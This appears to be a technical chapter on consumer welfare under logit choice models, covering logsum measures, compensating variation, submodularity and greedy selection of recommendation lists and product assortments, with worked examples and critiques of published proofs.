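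For larger changes, "the benefit in money" has more than one meaning. The *compensating variation* of a loss is the payment that would restore a person to their original utility after the loss. The *equivalent variation* is the amount that, if taken from them instead, would lower their utility by as much as the loss does. The two are equal without income effects. With income effects they can differ greatly, because what people would give up to keep something is limited by what they have, while the compensation they would need for losing it is not.

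Bhattacharya (2018), in *Empirical welfare analysis for discrete choice*, shows that both can be computed from choice probabilities alone, without assuming Gumbel shocks or any particular formula for utility. Suppose an option with price p disappears and other prices stay the same. Let q(r, y) be the probability that a person with income y would choose the option at price r. Then

average equivalent variation = ∫ q(r, y) dr, from r = p to infinity

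average compensating variation = ∫ q(r, y + r − p) dr, from r = p to infinity

The first formula works because anyone who would still choose the option at a price €10 higher loses at least €10 when it disappears. The demand curve therefore shows what share of people lose more than any given amount. The second formula raises income along with the price because the person receives compensation.

The method needs data in which prices vary widely, up to the point where nobody buys. If the data stop short of that point, the integral gives only a lower bound. For changes in quality, choice probabilities give only a range for the welfare change unless the analyst assumes more about preferences. Delle Site and colleagues describe an intermediate approach that keeps the shocks of the usual model, lets income enter the scores nonlinearly, and computes the compensating variation by numerical integration.

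Bhattacharya compares the new estimates with the logsum in data on 1,182 people who went fishing in Southern California from a beach, a pier, a private boat or a charter boat. These are the average losses for someone earning $4,000 a month:

| Change | Bhattacharya's estimate | Logsum |
|---|---|---|
| Beach and pier prices fall from $140 to $40, private-boat price rises from $12 to $72 | $42.57 | $19.21 |
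| Private boats banned | $536.37 | $1,212.40 |
| Charter boats banned | $588.16 | $280.29 |
| Beach catch rate falls from 0.53 to 0.06 fish an hour | at most $7.05 | $4.68 |

The logsum figures put the loss from banning private boats at more than four times the loss from banning charter boats, so a government that relied on them and had to ban one kind of boat would ban charter boats. Bhattacharya's estimates of the two losses are close, and the confidence interval for private boats, $292 to $705, includes the estimate for charter boats.

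The gap doesn't isolate income effects, because the two methods also fit different formulas to the choices, and Bhattacharya accepts that the data can't show which is closer to the truth. Both figures for private boats also look very large compared with the $55 average price of fishing from one. Still, the comparison shows that the logsum's assumptions can change a money estimate by a factor of two in either direction.

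### Comparing scenarios: a Dutch railway

To compare two scenarios, an analyst computes the average logsum for each, keeping the same people, weights, scale and zero point and changing only what the policy changes. De Jong and colleagues did this for the Rondje Randstad, a proposed high-speed rail link between Amsterdam, The Hague, Rotterdam and Utrecht. The Dutch national transport model had forecast travel in 2020 with and without the link, and the predicted effect was small. With the link, train journeys on an average working day rose from 861,487 to 870,569, and a commuter's average time on the train fell from 62.26 minutes to 61.62.

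The usual method, which planners call the *rule of a half*, multiplies the time saved by a value of time for everyone who already took the train, and counts half that amount for each new passenger. It treats the demand curve as a straight line, which causes little error when changes are small. In the congestion-charge example, it gives a loss of €1.498, compared with €1.500 from the logsum. But it cannot value a new alternative, which has no earlier travel time to compare with.

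De Jong and colleagues computed the change in the logsum by travel purpose and income group and converted it to money in two ways. The benefits to travellers for the whole of 2020, in 2003 euros, were:

| Method | Benefit |
|---|---|
| Rule of a half, time on the train only | €24 million |
| Rule of a half, with travel to and from stations | €58 million |
| Logsum, converted to minutes and then to euros | €44–51 million |
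| Logsum, converted with the model's own cost weights | €56 million |

The first two rows differ because they reflect different choices about which time savings to count. The logsum doesn't require this choice because it already includes everything that affects the scores, including waiting time. The logsum result is close to the €58 million, but de Jong and colleagues call this a coincidence because the calculations use different values of time, so the similarity doesn't confirm either method.

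Both ways of converting to money also had problems. Converting to minutes first meant using one value of time to predict journeys and another, from a separate survey, to value them. Converting directly was difficult because the model uses the logarithm of cost, so λ depends on the trip's cost and is undefined for a free trip such as a walk. The team entered a cost of one guilder, about €0.45, for free trips.

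The estimated difference between two scenarios also needs a margin of error. This margin should be computed for the difference itself, not from separate margins for each scenario, because both scenarios use the same estimated weights and much of the error cancels. One practical method is to draw many sets of weights from their estimated distribution, recompute both logsums with each set, and measure the spread of the differences.

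### Units for a free platform

A free video app has no prices, so λ cannot be estimated from its choice data. Some transport appraisals also express benefits in units other than money. One in San Francisco divided the logsum by the weight on travel time instead of the weight on price, and so reported benefits in minutes. A platform could divide by the weight on anything its users dislike that varies in amount, such as seconds of advertising before a video or the time a video takes to load.

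Suppose each second of advertising lowers v/β by 0.02. Dropping the travel film lowers the logsum by 0.060, or 0.120 in units of β, so the loss is equivalent to six seconds of advertising. The equivalence is exact only for a user who always watches something, because someone who closes the app sees no advertisement, whereas a euro has the same value whatever the user does. The length of the advertisements should also vary at random. If the platform puts longer ones before its most popular videos, the estimates will understate users' dislike of advertising and overstate every benefit measured in seconds.

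Viewing time is a poor substitute. Commuters want to spend less time on a train, but a minute of video may be a pleasure or a waste, and the logit model gives no way to tell which. If the platform needs a figure in euros, it could vary the price of an advertisement-free subscription and estimate how much users pay to avoid a second of advertising. That figure would come from people who consider subscribing, who may value their time more than other users do.

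## Why an added item raises the measure

Adding a video to a user's list always raises the logsum, however bad the video is. If the exponentials for the old list sum to S, adding a video with score v makes the sum S + exp(v/β). The extra term is positive for any score, and the logarithm increases with the sum, so the logsum rises.

The list of videos A, B and C, with scores of 1, 2 and 3, β = 1 and no outside option, has a logsum of 3.408. Adding a video D with a score of 0, which is worse than all the others, raises the sum of exponentials from 30.193 to 31.193 and the logsum to 3.440. Even a video with a score of −10 would raise the logsum, though only by 0.0000015.

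### The size of the gain

The marginal gain is the difference between the two logsums:

β log(S + exp(v/β)) − β log S = −β log( S / (S + exp(v/β)) )

The fraction on the right is the probability that the user picks one of the old items from the new list. If p is the probability that the user picks the new item, the fraction is 1 − p, so

gain = −β log(1 − p)

In the example, p is 3.2% and the gain is 0.033. When p is small, the gain is slightly more than βp. The gain is 0.105β at p = 10%, 0.693β at 50%, and 2.303β at 90%.

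The same formula gives the loss from removing an item. For the travel film, which has a choice probability of 11.3%, the loss is −0.5 × log 0.887, the same 0.060 as before. If several items are added at once, p is their combined probability.

The formula makes it easy to check a claimed benefit. Suppose a platform reports that a new row of videos raised average welfare by 0.2β, and that 3% of choices now go to that row. The formula gives a gain of only 0.030β, so most of the reported benefit must have another source. Perhaps the scores of the old videos changed at the same time, or the zero point changed between the two calculations.

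Differences between users could also explain part of the gap. If 5% of users pick from the new row 60% of the time and nobody else does, its overall share is still 3%, but the average gain is 0.046β. The gain rises more than proportionally with p, so the analyst should apply the formula to each group of users and then average the gains.

### Why a bad item still helps

A user picks D only on the 3.2% of evenings when its shock is large enough to beat the other three videos. On those evenings D's utility averages 3.440, all of it from the shock, while the best of the other three would have averaged 2.424. The user gains an average of 1.016 on those evenings and nothing on the rest, which comes to 0.033 per evening.

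Mean-score welfare falls from 2.575 to 2.493, as it did with the travel film. The average shock of the chosen video rises by more, from 0.832 to 0.948, so welfare rises only if we count shocks as part of it, which a later section discusses.

Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, describe this gain as an *option value* because each added item offers another chance of a good shock and "has no downside". The reasoning doesn't need the logit formula. For any one evening's shocks, adding D to A, B and C raises the best available utility if D's utility is higher than the other three, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Since the best utility can't fall on any evening, its average can't fall either.

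The argument works for any distribution of shocks, including shocks that are correlated across items, so adding an item never lowers expected utility in any random utility model. It assumes that the old items keep their scores and shocks when the list grows, and that the user finds the best item without effort or error. It doesn't apply if a longer list makes the user tired or more likely to misclick.

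It also shows only that welfare doesn't fall. For welfare to rise, the new item must sometimes be the best. Gumbel shocks guarantee this because they have no upper limit. If every shock lay between −1 and 1, D's utility could never exceed 1 and C's could never drop below 2, so adding D would not raise welfare. Adding D would also leave welfare unchanged if D always had the same shock as C, because C would then beat D by 3 points every evening.

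### A model that cannot find harm

Monotonicity can determine the answer to a policy question before anyone looks at the data. *Demand Estimation with Variable Choice Sets* (Baker and George, 2026) studies Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that Americans on Medicare can choose instead of the traditional public programme. Until 2019, regulators limited how many similar plans an insurer could offer, partly because they thought duplicates confused people. After they dropped the rule, the average number of plans in a county rose from 6.8 in 2018 to 15.5 in 2024.

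Baker and George value the extra plans by comparing each county's 2024 plans with a shorter list. They remove the plans with the fewest members until the county is back to its 2018 number. Their model is a nested logit, a relative of the logit model in which plans of the same type have correlated shocks. In the model's standard form, the estimated benefit is $0.95 per eligible person per month. About 97% of counties gain and none lose. The other 3% had no more plans than in 2018.

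The standard model would have found that no county lost whatever the Medicare data showed, because the shorter list of plans is part of the longer one and the model "cannot represent a welfare loss from added variety". Baker and George therefore add a term that lets each plan's appeal fall as the number of plans grows. With this term, the data support a negative effect, the average benefit drops to $0.67, and 2% of counties lose.

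The size of this correction is uncertain. The 95% interval for the average benefit runs from $0.27 to $0.88, and the interval for the share of counties that lose runs from zero to 15%. But the estimates still indicate an overall benefit, and this time the model could have shown a loss.

In this model, one unit of utility is worth about $30 a month, so the $0.95 benefit is about 0.032 units. Under the gain formula, that corresponds to between 3% and 4% of eligible people choosing one of the extra plans.

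### Preference for flexibility

Economists have also studied the value of a longer list by asking how people choose between lists. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers someone who first chooses a list of options and later picks one from it. This person has a *preference for flexibility* if they consider every list at least as good as any shorter list contained in it.

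Someone who knows what they will want later values a set by its best member. For them, two sets combined are no better than the better of the two. Kreps allows the combined set to be strictly better, and shows that someone with this preference behaves as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. The logsum also gives the combined set a higher value. A alone is worth 1 and B alone is worth 2, but a list with both is worth 2.313. The extra 0.313 is the benefit of being able to wait until the evening to decide.

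Many different sets of possible future tastes could explain the same preferences between lists. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, enlarge the range of options so that the preferences determine the set of possible tastes essentially uniquely. They also allow for a longer list to be worse, because a person may prefer commitment. For example, someone trying to get an early night might prefer a list without the latest episode of a gripping series.

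A platform usually sees only the second stage, when users pick from lists it has already chosen. It infers the value of flexibility from how much those picks vary. Ahn and Sarver (2013) study when this inference is sound. They identify the conditions under which the same tastes drive a person's preference for flexibility and their later choices, so that the person correctly anticipates what they will do. They also describe people who completely overlook some of the tastes they later have. Such people would undervalue a longer list beforehand, even if they later benefited from it.

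Fudenberg and Strzalecki give an example in which both stages can be observed. A reader can subscribe to a magazine and receive every issue, or decide whether to buy each issue separately. If price is ignored and β = 1, the freedom to skip an issue is worth −log(1 − π) per issue before discounting, where π is the probability that the reader would skip it. This is the gain formula with "skip this issue" as the added item. A reader who would skip one issue in ten should value that freedom at 0.105 per issue. If readers subscribe much more often than this predicts, even when subscribing saves no money, they value flexibility less than the logsum implies.

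### Growth with the length of the list

If all n items have the same score v, the logsum equals the upper limit derived earlier:

v + β log n

Going from 10 items to 100 adds β log 10, or about 2.30β, to the measure. Going from 100 to 1,000 adds the same amount, although it takes 900 new items instead of 90. The measure therefore grows slowly but without limit. At β = 1, it is 3.04 for a list of 21 videos with scores of 0, slightly more than for a list containing only C.

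Fudenberg and Strzalecki describe an equivalent form of the logit model that explains the log n. In that form, a list's value is the average score of the chosen item plus β times the *entropy* of the choice probabilities, −Σ P(i) log P(i), which measures how unpredictable the choice is. For A, B and C the entropy is 0.832, the same as the average shock of the chosen video. With n equal items the entropy is log n, its maximum. So when a platform adds items of the same quality, the logsum rises only because the user's choice becomes harder to predict.

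The logarithmic growth also depends on the Gumbel distribution. The table gives the expected value of the highest of n independent shocks, which is how much the value of a list of n items with the same score exceeds that score. All four distributions have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.28, as Gumbel shocks do at β = 1. The reversed Gumbel is the mirror image of the Gumbel, with its long tail on the low side, and the uniform distribution makes every value between −2.22 and 2.22 equally likely.

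| Items | Gumbel | Normal | Reversed Gumbel | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.97 | 1.57 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 3.22 | 2.20 | 2.18 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 4.16 | 2.58 | 2.22 |

The shock distribution hardly matters with two items but matters a great deal with a thousand. Expanding a list from 10 items to 1,000 adds 4.61 to the measure under Gumbel shocks, 2.18 under normal shocks and 0.40 under uniform shocks.

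In every column, the most recently added of n equal items is the best on 1 in n evenings. The distributions differ in how far that item then beats the runner-up. The upper tail of the Gumbel distribution is close to exponential, so an item that exceeds a high threshold exceeds it by about β on average, however high the threshold is. The normal distribution has a thinner tail, so the winning margin shrinks as the list grows. Uniform shocks have a maximum, and on a long list the runner-up is already close to it.

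The winning margin also matters for prices, because a seller can charge extra for being better than the buyer's next choice. Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms*, analyse markups, the amounts by which prices exceed costs, in markets with many firms. Their 2012 draft shows that with n firms the markup is proportional to

1 / ( n F′[F⁻¹(1 − 1/n)] )

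where F(x) is the probability that a shock falls below x. For Gumbel shocks this expression approaches β, so competition among a large number of firms barely lowers the markup. For normal shocks the markup shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log n), and Gabaix and colleagues calculate that going from 10 firms to 1,000 only halves it.

For uniform shocks, the expression falls in proportion to 1/n. The newest item is also the best only 1 time in n, so the gain from adding it falls roughly in proportion to 1/n². *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026), a paper on paying musicians whose work contributes to AI-generated music, gives the exact numbers for values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of K draws averages K/(K + 1), and one more draw adds 1/((K + 1)(K + 2)). The eleventh draw adds 1/132, and the 101st adds about 1/10,000.

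Choice data may not show which column applies. *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* (2024) compares the logit model with one that uses reversed Gumbel shocks. With two options, the models predict the same choices, because the difference between two shocks has the same distribution in both. Their predictions diverge as the number of options grows, so longer lists can help distinguish them. But if all the items are equally good, every distribution in the table predicts that the user picks each one with probability 1/n. A platform that estimates the logit model on short lists and uses it to value a catalogue of thousands is therefore relying on the shape of a tail about which its data may provide little evidence.

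### When a creator joins a platform

Yao and colleagues apply monotonicity to a platform where each creator supplies one item and each user sees a top-K list. In Proposition 2, they state that total user welfare strictly increases when another creator joins and everyone else's content stays the same. Their proof compares each user's K best items before and after the creator joins. The exponentials of the new K best add up to at least as much as those of the old K best, so welfare can't fall. But the proof doesn't rule out equal sums, so it doesn't establish a strict increase.

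Adding an item often leaves total welfare unchanged. If K is 2, a user with A, B and C available sees B and C, and the list is worth 3.313. When D's creator joins with a score of 0, the user still sees B and C, so the list is worth the same. If this is true for every user, total welfare doesn't change. In their proof that welfare is submodular, Yao and colleagues put the gain at zero when the newcomer scores no higher than the lowest item on the list. Welfare increases only if a higher-scoring item replaces a lower-scoring one on at least one user's list.

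Adding an item may not raise the measure even when the list has an empty place. When the platform has only K − 1 creators, Yao and colleagues fill the last place with a default item that has a score of 0. With K = 4, the measure for the list of A, B and C is already 3.440, and replacing the default item with D doesn't raise it.

The correction changes their later results only slightly. They use Proposition 2 to bound how much competition between creators can reduce welfare. With the weaker version, their argument still gives the same bound, but as "at most" rather than "less than".

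A new item that makes the list pushes another off, so the gain formula needs a second term. Suppose E has a score of 2.5 and replaces B when K is 2. E's choice probability on the new list is 37.8%, which by itself would mean a gain of 0.474. But B had a choice probability of 26.9% on the old list, so losing it lowers the measure by 0.313. The net gain is 0.161, and counting only E's contribution would overstate it nearly threefold.

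Because the new list doesn't contain all the old items, the evening-by-evening argument no longer rules out a fall in welfare. Yao and colleagues' result also relies on independent shocks. If E is a near-copy of C and always has the same shock, the user never prefers it to C. Welfare from the list of C and E is then only 3, which is 0.313 lower than before, even though E has a higher score than the video it replaced. A later section covers such duplicates.

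Yao and colleagues interpret the proposition to mean that users' welfare "will always increase" when a platform has more competitors. This claim goes further than the proof, because real creators may change what they make when a rival arrives. With independent shocks, E's arrival cuts C's share of this user's choices from 73% to 62%. If C's creator then spends less on production and C's score falls from 3 to 2.5, the list is worth 3.193, less than before E joined. In Yao and colleagues' simulations with film ratings, creators do adjust their content, and average welfare still rises with the number of creators. This is some evidence that entry helps users in practice, but it comes from simulated creators that follow one learning rule.

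## Diminishing gains and choosing which items to offer

Adding an item always raises the logsum, but the gain shrinks as the list grows. With β = 1 and no outside option, adding a video with a score of 0 to a list containing only A (score 1) raises the logsum by 0.313. If the list also contains B (score 2), the gain is 0.094, and with C (score 3) as well it is 0.033. This property, called submodularity, is useful to a platform because it ensures that a simple method of choosing items can't produce a very bad list.

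### Why the gains shrink

Suppose the exponentials for the current list sum to S. Adding an item with score v raises the logsum by

β log(S + exp(v/β)) − β log S = β log(1 + exp(v/β)/S)

A longer list has a larger S, so the fraction and the gain are both smaller. This happens because the logarithm is concave, meaning that adding a fixed amount to a larger number raises its logarithm by less. *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026), a paper on the software that surrounds AI agents, uses this argument for a weighted sum of terms of the form log(1 + sum). Total welfare has the same form when users differ and the outside option has a score of 0.

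The property also holds evening by evening, without the formula. Fix one evening's shocks, and let M be the utility of the best option on the list. A new item with utility u brings a gain of

max(0, u − M)

A new item adds to the chooser's utility only if it beats M, the highest utility already on the list, and the gain is the difference. Putting other items on the list first can raise M but never lower it, so the gain from a given item can't grow as the list expands. This is true for every draw of the shocks, so it is also true on average. Like monotonicity, it holds for any distribution of shocks.

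Total welfare is also submodular, because the inequality for each user still holds when we sum it over users with any non-negative weights. *MiA-Signature* (2026), which selects summaries of long texts for a language model, relies on the same two facts: a maximum over a growing set is submodular, and so is a sum of submodular functions with non-negative weights.

Mean-score welfare is not submodular. Adding a video with a score of 0 to a list of one video with a score of 1 lowers the average score of the chosen video by 0.269. If the list has two videos with a score of 1, the average falls by only 0.155. The gain is therefore larger (less negative) on the longer list, so the guarantees below don't apply to this measure.

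### Top-K lists

When each user sees only a top-K list, a new item pushes an old one off, so the evening-by-evening argument no longer works. Yao and colleagues work through cases for a single user to prove, in their Lemma 2, that welfare is still submodular in the set of available items.

Rescale utility so that β = 1, and call the exponential of an item's score its weight. Let the weights on the current list be w₁ ≤ w₂ ≤ … ≤ w_K, and let a be the sum of all of them except w₁ and w₂. Two new items, x and y, might join the platform. We need to show that x brings no more welfare after y has joined than before:

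W(S and x) − W(S) ≥ W(S, x and y) − W(S and y)

Rearranging the terms shows that this inequality is symmetric in x and y, so we can assume that y scores at least as high as x.

- If w_x ≤ w₁, x doesn't improve the list in either order, and both gains are 0.
- If w_x > w₁ and K = 1, x brings log(w_x/w₁) when it joins first. It brings nothing after y, which already holds the only place.
- If w_x > w₁ and K is at least 2, x replaces the lowest item when it joins first, for a gain of log[(w_x + w₂ + a)/(w₁ + w₂ + a)]. If y has joined already, w₁ is gone and x has to beat w₂. If it can't, its gain is 0. If it can, its gain is log[(w_x + w_y + a)/(w_y + w₂ + a)].

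To compare the last two gains, multiply each numerator by the other's denominator and subtract:

(w_x + w₂ + a)(w_y + w₂ + a) − (w₁ + w₂ + a)(w_x + w_y + a) = (w₂ − w₁)(w₁ + w₂ + a) + (w_x − w₁)(w_y − w₁)

Neither term on the right can be negative, so the gain before y joins is at least as large as the gain after.

The lemma is true, but its published proof needs two small repairs. The proof assumes that x scores at least as high as y, but under that assumption its K = 1 case is wrong, because a higher-scoring x would replace y and bring a gain. The proof also omits the case where x falls below w₂.

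In the earlier example with K = 2, video E (score 2.5) replaced B and added 0.161. If a video with a score of 2.7 had already replaced B, E would not make the list and would add nothing.

Yao and colleagues use the lemma to bound the harm from competition between creators. The lemma also applies to a platform deciding which films to license when each subscriber will see only the K films that suit them best.

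### Adding items and improving items

The gain from adding an item shrinks as the list grows, but the gain from raising one item's score by a point grows with the score because the logsum is convex in the scores. The table compares the two, with β = 1 and an outside option at 0. In one column, a single video's score rises one point at a time from 0. The other column is for adding videos with a score of 2 to an empty list.

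| Step | Gain from raising the score | Gain from adding a video |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.620 | 2.127 |
| 2 | 0.814 | 0.632 |
| 3 | 0.922 | 0.384 |

Each added video faces more competition than the last, whereas the improved video faces the same competition at every step.

The derivative of the logsum with respect to an item's score is that item's choice probability, so a platform making small improvements to videos for one user should start with the video that user already watches most. This rule does not cover choosing videos to fill empty places on a list.

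### One user or many

For one user, the best list of K items is the K with the highest scores. The logsum depends only on the sum of the exponentials, and swapping an item for a higher-scoring one always raises that sum. This list also maximises the probability that the user picks something. *Diversified Multinomial Logit Contextual Bandits* (Ann, Hwang and Oh, 2026) describes ranking by score as optimal for that goal in the ordinary logit model.

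Ranking can fail when different users share one list, such as the front page for visitors who haven't logged in. Suppose 60 sports fans and 40 travel fans see the same page, which has room for two videos, with β = 1 and an outside option at 0. For sports fans, a cup final scores 3, a league match 2.8 and a travel film 0. For travel fans, the travel film scores 2 and both matches score 0. The average scores are 1.8 for the cup final, 1.68 for the league match and 0.8 for the travel film, so ranking by average score picks the two matches.

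| List | Logsum, each sports fan | Logsum, each travel fan | Total for 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup final and league match | 3.625 | 1.099 | 261.5 |
| Cup final and travel film | 3.095 | 2.240 | 275.3 |
| League match and travel film | 2.915 | 2.240 | 264.5 |

*Greedy selection* finds the best list here. It starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the item with the largest marginal gain. Alone, the cup final is worth 210.6, the league match 199.3 and the travel film 126.7, so the cup final goes first. The league match would then add only 50.8, because sports fans already have something to watch. The travel film would add 64.6, so it goes second.

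Part of each total comes from videos that a group likes no better than closing the app. On the football list, travel fans contribute 43.9 of the 261.5, all of it from two videos that score 0 for them. Each travel fan adds log 3, or 1.099, because they have three equally unappealing options instead of one. On the mixed list, only 7.3 of the 275.3 comes from videos that score 0 for the group in question.

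If we left these contributions out, the totals would be 217.5 and 268.0, and the mixed list would lead by 50.5 instead of 13.8. Leaving them out can also change which list wins: with between 22 and 31 travel fans among the 100 users, the two football videos win under the full logsum, but the mixed list wins if videos that score 0 for a group add nothing to that group's welfare. A platform with a small minority audience should therefore check how much of that audience's measured welfare comes from items it has little interest in.

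Finding the best shared list is hard in general. Suppose each video scores 1 for the people it suits and 0 for everyone else. When β is very small, a user's logsum is close to 1 if the list has anything that suits them and close to 0 if it doesn't. The best list is then the one that has something suitable for the most people. This problem is called *maximum coverage*, and it is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Trying every list isn't practical because 1,000 videos and five places allow about eight trillion lists, while greedy selection evaluates only 4,990.

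### How close greedy selection gets

In 1978, George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved that greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value for any monotone submodular measure in which the empty list has value 0.

The proof tracks the gap in value between the current list and the best list of K items. Adding all K of the best list's items to the current list would close the gap, because by monotonicity the result is worth at least as much as the best list. By submodularity, the combined gain is no more than the sum of the gains from adding each item separately, so at least one of these items must close at least 1/K of the gap by itself. Greedy selection adds the item with the largest gain, so it closes at least that much.

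Each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/K of the remaining gap, so K steps leave at most (1 − 1/K)^K of the original gap. This is below 1/e, so they close at least 63% of it. The guarantee is better for short lists, at 75% for two items and 67% for five.

Greedy selection can miss the best list. For example, a site can offer two of three videos to an audience of 50 sports fans and 50 travel fans. A sports video scores 3 for sports fans and 0 for travel fans, a travel video has the reverse scores, and a comedy clip scores 2 for everyone. The comedy clip is the best single video, so greedy selection picks it first and then adds one of the others, for an average logsum of 2.794. The best pair is the sports and travel videos, with an average of 3.095. Greedy selection therefore reaches 90% of the best value, well above the 75% guarantee.

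The proof also shows why the empty list must be worth 0. It guarantees that greedy selection achieves a share of the improvement over the empty list, which equals the same share of the total only if the empty list is worth 0. Suppose an analyst measures scores from a different zero point, which subtracts 2.5 from every logsum. The two averages become 0.294 and 0.595, and greedy selection now reaches only 49%, although the lists and the users' choices are the same. With no outside option, the empty list is worth minus infinity and the guarantee is meaningless. Giving the outside option a score of 0 makes the empty list worth 0.

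Papers don't always state this condition. *EXACT* (2026), on personalising the output of language models, requires a "normalized" measure, one that is 0 for the empty set. *Top-k Pareto Bandits* (2026) states the theorem for any monotone submodular function. Its own application meets the condition, because it measures a volume that is 0 for the empty set, but applying that version of the theorem to logsums with another zero point could give a false guarantee.

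After running greedy selection, a platform can often use the same reasoning to get a better guarantee than 63%. The best list can't be worth more than the greedy list plus the K largest gains still available from the items left out. In the football example, the only item left out is the league match, which would add 37.4. No list of two can therefore be worth more than 312.7, so the platform knows, without checking other lists, that the greedy list achieves at least 88% of the best value.

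Greedy selection also produces one ordering that works for lists of every length. As *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* points out, the first k items in the ordering are exactly what greedy selection would choose for a list of k. A platform could show the first three on a phone and the first ten on a television, and the guarantee would hold for both. But the guarantee applies only to computed welfare. If the estimated scores are wrong, a list with 90% of the best computed welfare may have a much smaller share of the best real welfare.

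### Recent work on greedy selection

No fast method can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e for every monotone submodular measure, a limit that Ann and colleagues attribute to work by Uriel Feige in 1998. Particular measures may allow a higher guarantee. Ann and colleagues study a logit model in which a more diverse list makes the user less likely to leave without choosing anything. Ranking by score is no longer optimal in this model. They state that greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/(e + 1), or about 73%, of the best possible click probability, however strong the diversity effect is.

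That claim is too broad. The paper's proof treats click probability as a concave function of the logarithm of the list's appeal, which is true only when the click probability is above one half. Suppose diversity is the number of topics a list covers, and every item's v/β starts at −11 and rises by 2 for each topic covered. Item P covers topics 1 to 3, Q covers 4 to 6, and R covers 2 to 5. If the list has two places, greedy selection takes R first because it covers the most topics, then P or Q, for a click probability of 42%. P and Q together would give 84%. The paper's later results limit the size of the parameters, which rules out extreme cases like this one. In its simulations, choosing items one at a time did about as well as checking every possible list and took far less time.

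Greedy selection can also serve as a benchmark for other methods. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) concerns deliberative polling, in which participants consider arguments before giving their opinions. It proposes rules for choosing arguments without regard to their content, so that nobody has to trust a system that judges it. To measure how much this restriction reduces the coverage of reasons, it compares the selected arguments with a greedy selection based on which reasons each argument contains. Coverage fell short of the greedy benchmark by 0.031, with a margin of 0.014. Greedy selection may itself fall short of the best possible coverage, so the true loss could be somewhat larger.

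Some goals a platform might reasonably have are not submodular. *EXACT* gives a weaker guarantee for measures that are nearly submodular. It uses a *submodularity ratio*, γ, which compares the sum of items' separate gains with their combined gain. Greedy selection then achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best value, which is 63% when γ is 1 and 39% when γ is 0.5. *MiA-Signature* subtracts a penalty for similar items, and its guarantee applies only to the measure without the penalty.

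A platform that cares only about its worst-served group can lose the guarantee altogether. Suppose a sports video scores 3 for sports fans and −5 for travel fans, a travel video has the reverse scores, and a dull clip scores 0 for both. The sports and travel videos together give each group a logsum of 3.05. But either one alone leaves one group's logsum near 0, so greedy selection picks the dull clip first. After the second pick, the worse-off group's logsum is 0.70, 23% of the best value.

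### Balancing welfare against revenue

Stocking everything maximises users' welfare if space is unlimited, but it can reduce a shop's revenue, because a cheap product can draw customers away from an expensive one. Under the logit model, adding a product raises expected revenue per visitor only if it brings in more per sale than the shop already earns per visitor. *The Value of Experiments in Assortment Optimization* (2026) cites Kalyan Talluri and Garrett van Ryzin (2004) for the resulting rule that, for some k, the assortment with the highest expected revenue is the k products that bring in the most per sale.

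In *Revenue-Utility Tradeoff in Assortment Optimization under the Multinomial Logit Model*, Sumida, Gallego and colleagues (2021) maximise expected revenue plus α times the logsum, where α is the weight on customers' welfare. They set β to 1 and the score of buying nothing to 0. In their example, a shop can offer at most two of four products. The products earn 6, 3, 2 and 1 per sale, and the exponentials of their scores are 2, 1, 5 and 8.

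| Weight on welfare (α) | Best list | Expected revenue | Logsum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.87 | Product 1 | 4.00 | 1.10 |
| 0.87 to 1.44 | Products 1 and 2 | 3.75 | 1.39 |
| 1.44 to 2.62 | Products 1 and 3 | 2.75 | 2.08 |
| Above 2.62 | Products 3 and 4 | 1.29 | 2.64 |

When α is 0, the shop leaves a place empty. Product 1 alone earns 4 per visitor, and product 2 brings in only 3 per sale, so adding it would lower revenue.

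Sumida and colleagues prove that the combined problem is equivalent to maximising revenue alone after adding the same bonus to every product's revenue. The bonus is α(1 + V), where V is the sum of the exponentials for the products on the best list. With α = 1, the best list is products 1 and 2, so V is 3 and the bonus is 4. With the bonus, the products bring in 10, 7, 6 and 5 per sale. Products 1 and 2 together earn 6.75 per visitor, more than any other permitted list.

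The bonus works because it pays the shop for each sale, and a customer's logsum depends only on the probability of buying something. Because the bonus also leaves the order of the products' revenues unchanged, the best assortment when space is unlimited still consists of the products with the highest revenue, and a larger α only adds products to it. But V depends on the assortment the shop is trying to find, so Sumida and colleagues compute a set of candidate assortments that contains the best one for every value of α.

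One natural value for α is 1/λ, where λ is the marginal utility of income. A euro of benefit to the customer then counts as much as a euro of revenue. If the products cost nothing to supply, the shop maximises the total benefit to itself and its customers.

Giving welfare a little weight may cost a firm very little revenue. In a simulated case with 1,000 products and room for 100, Sumida and colleagues find a list that raises the logsum by 11.89% and lowers revenue by less than 1%. The 11.89% depends on setting the value of buying nothing to 0. The probability that a customer buys nothing does not depend on this choice, and it falls by 16.46%. In this simulation, the products with the highest revenue are the least attractive, so revenue and welfare conflict strongly. Using Expedia hotel search data, Sumida and colleagues also report large gains in utility for small losses of revenue when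 the firm chooses prices.

These results assume that all customers have the same scores. With several types of customer, maximising revenue is NP-hard, as *Combinatorial Inference on the Optimal Assortment in Multinomial Logit Models* (2023) notes. The 63% guarantee doesn't apply, because revenue can fall when the shop adds a product.

### Which providers to keep

A platform's recommendations also affect which items will be available later, because content providers without enough viewers may leave. *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020) studies a platform where each provider needs a minimum audience in every period to stay.

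In one of their examples, a platform has six users and three providers, and each provider needs two users to stay. If the platform sends each user to the closest match, the providers get three, two and one users. Total welfare starts just above 10, but the third provider then leaves, its user gets nothing, and welfare falls to just above 8 in every later period. If the platform instead redirects two users who are almost indifferent between providers, each loses a tiny amount, but all three providers stay and welfare remains just below 10.

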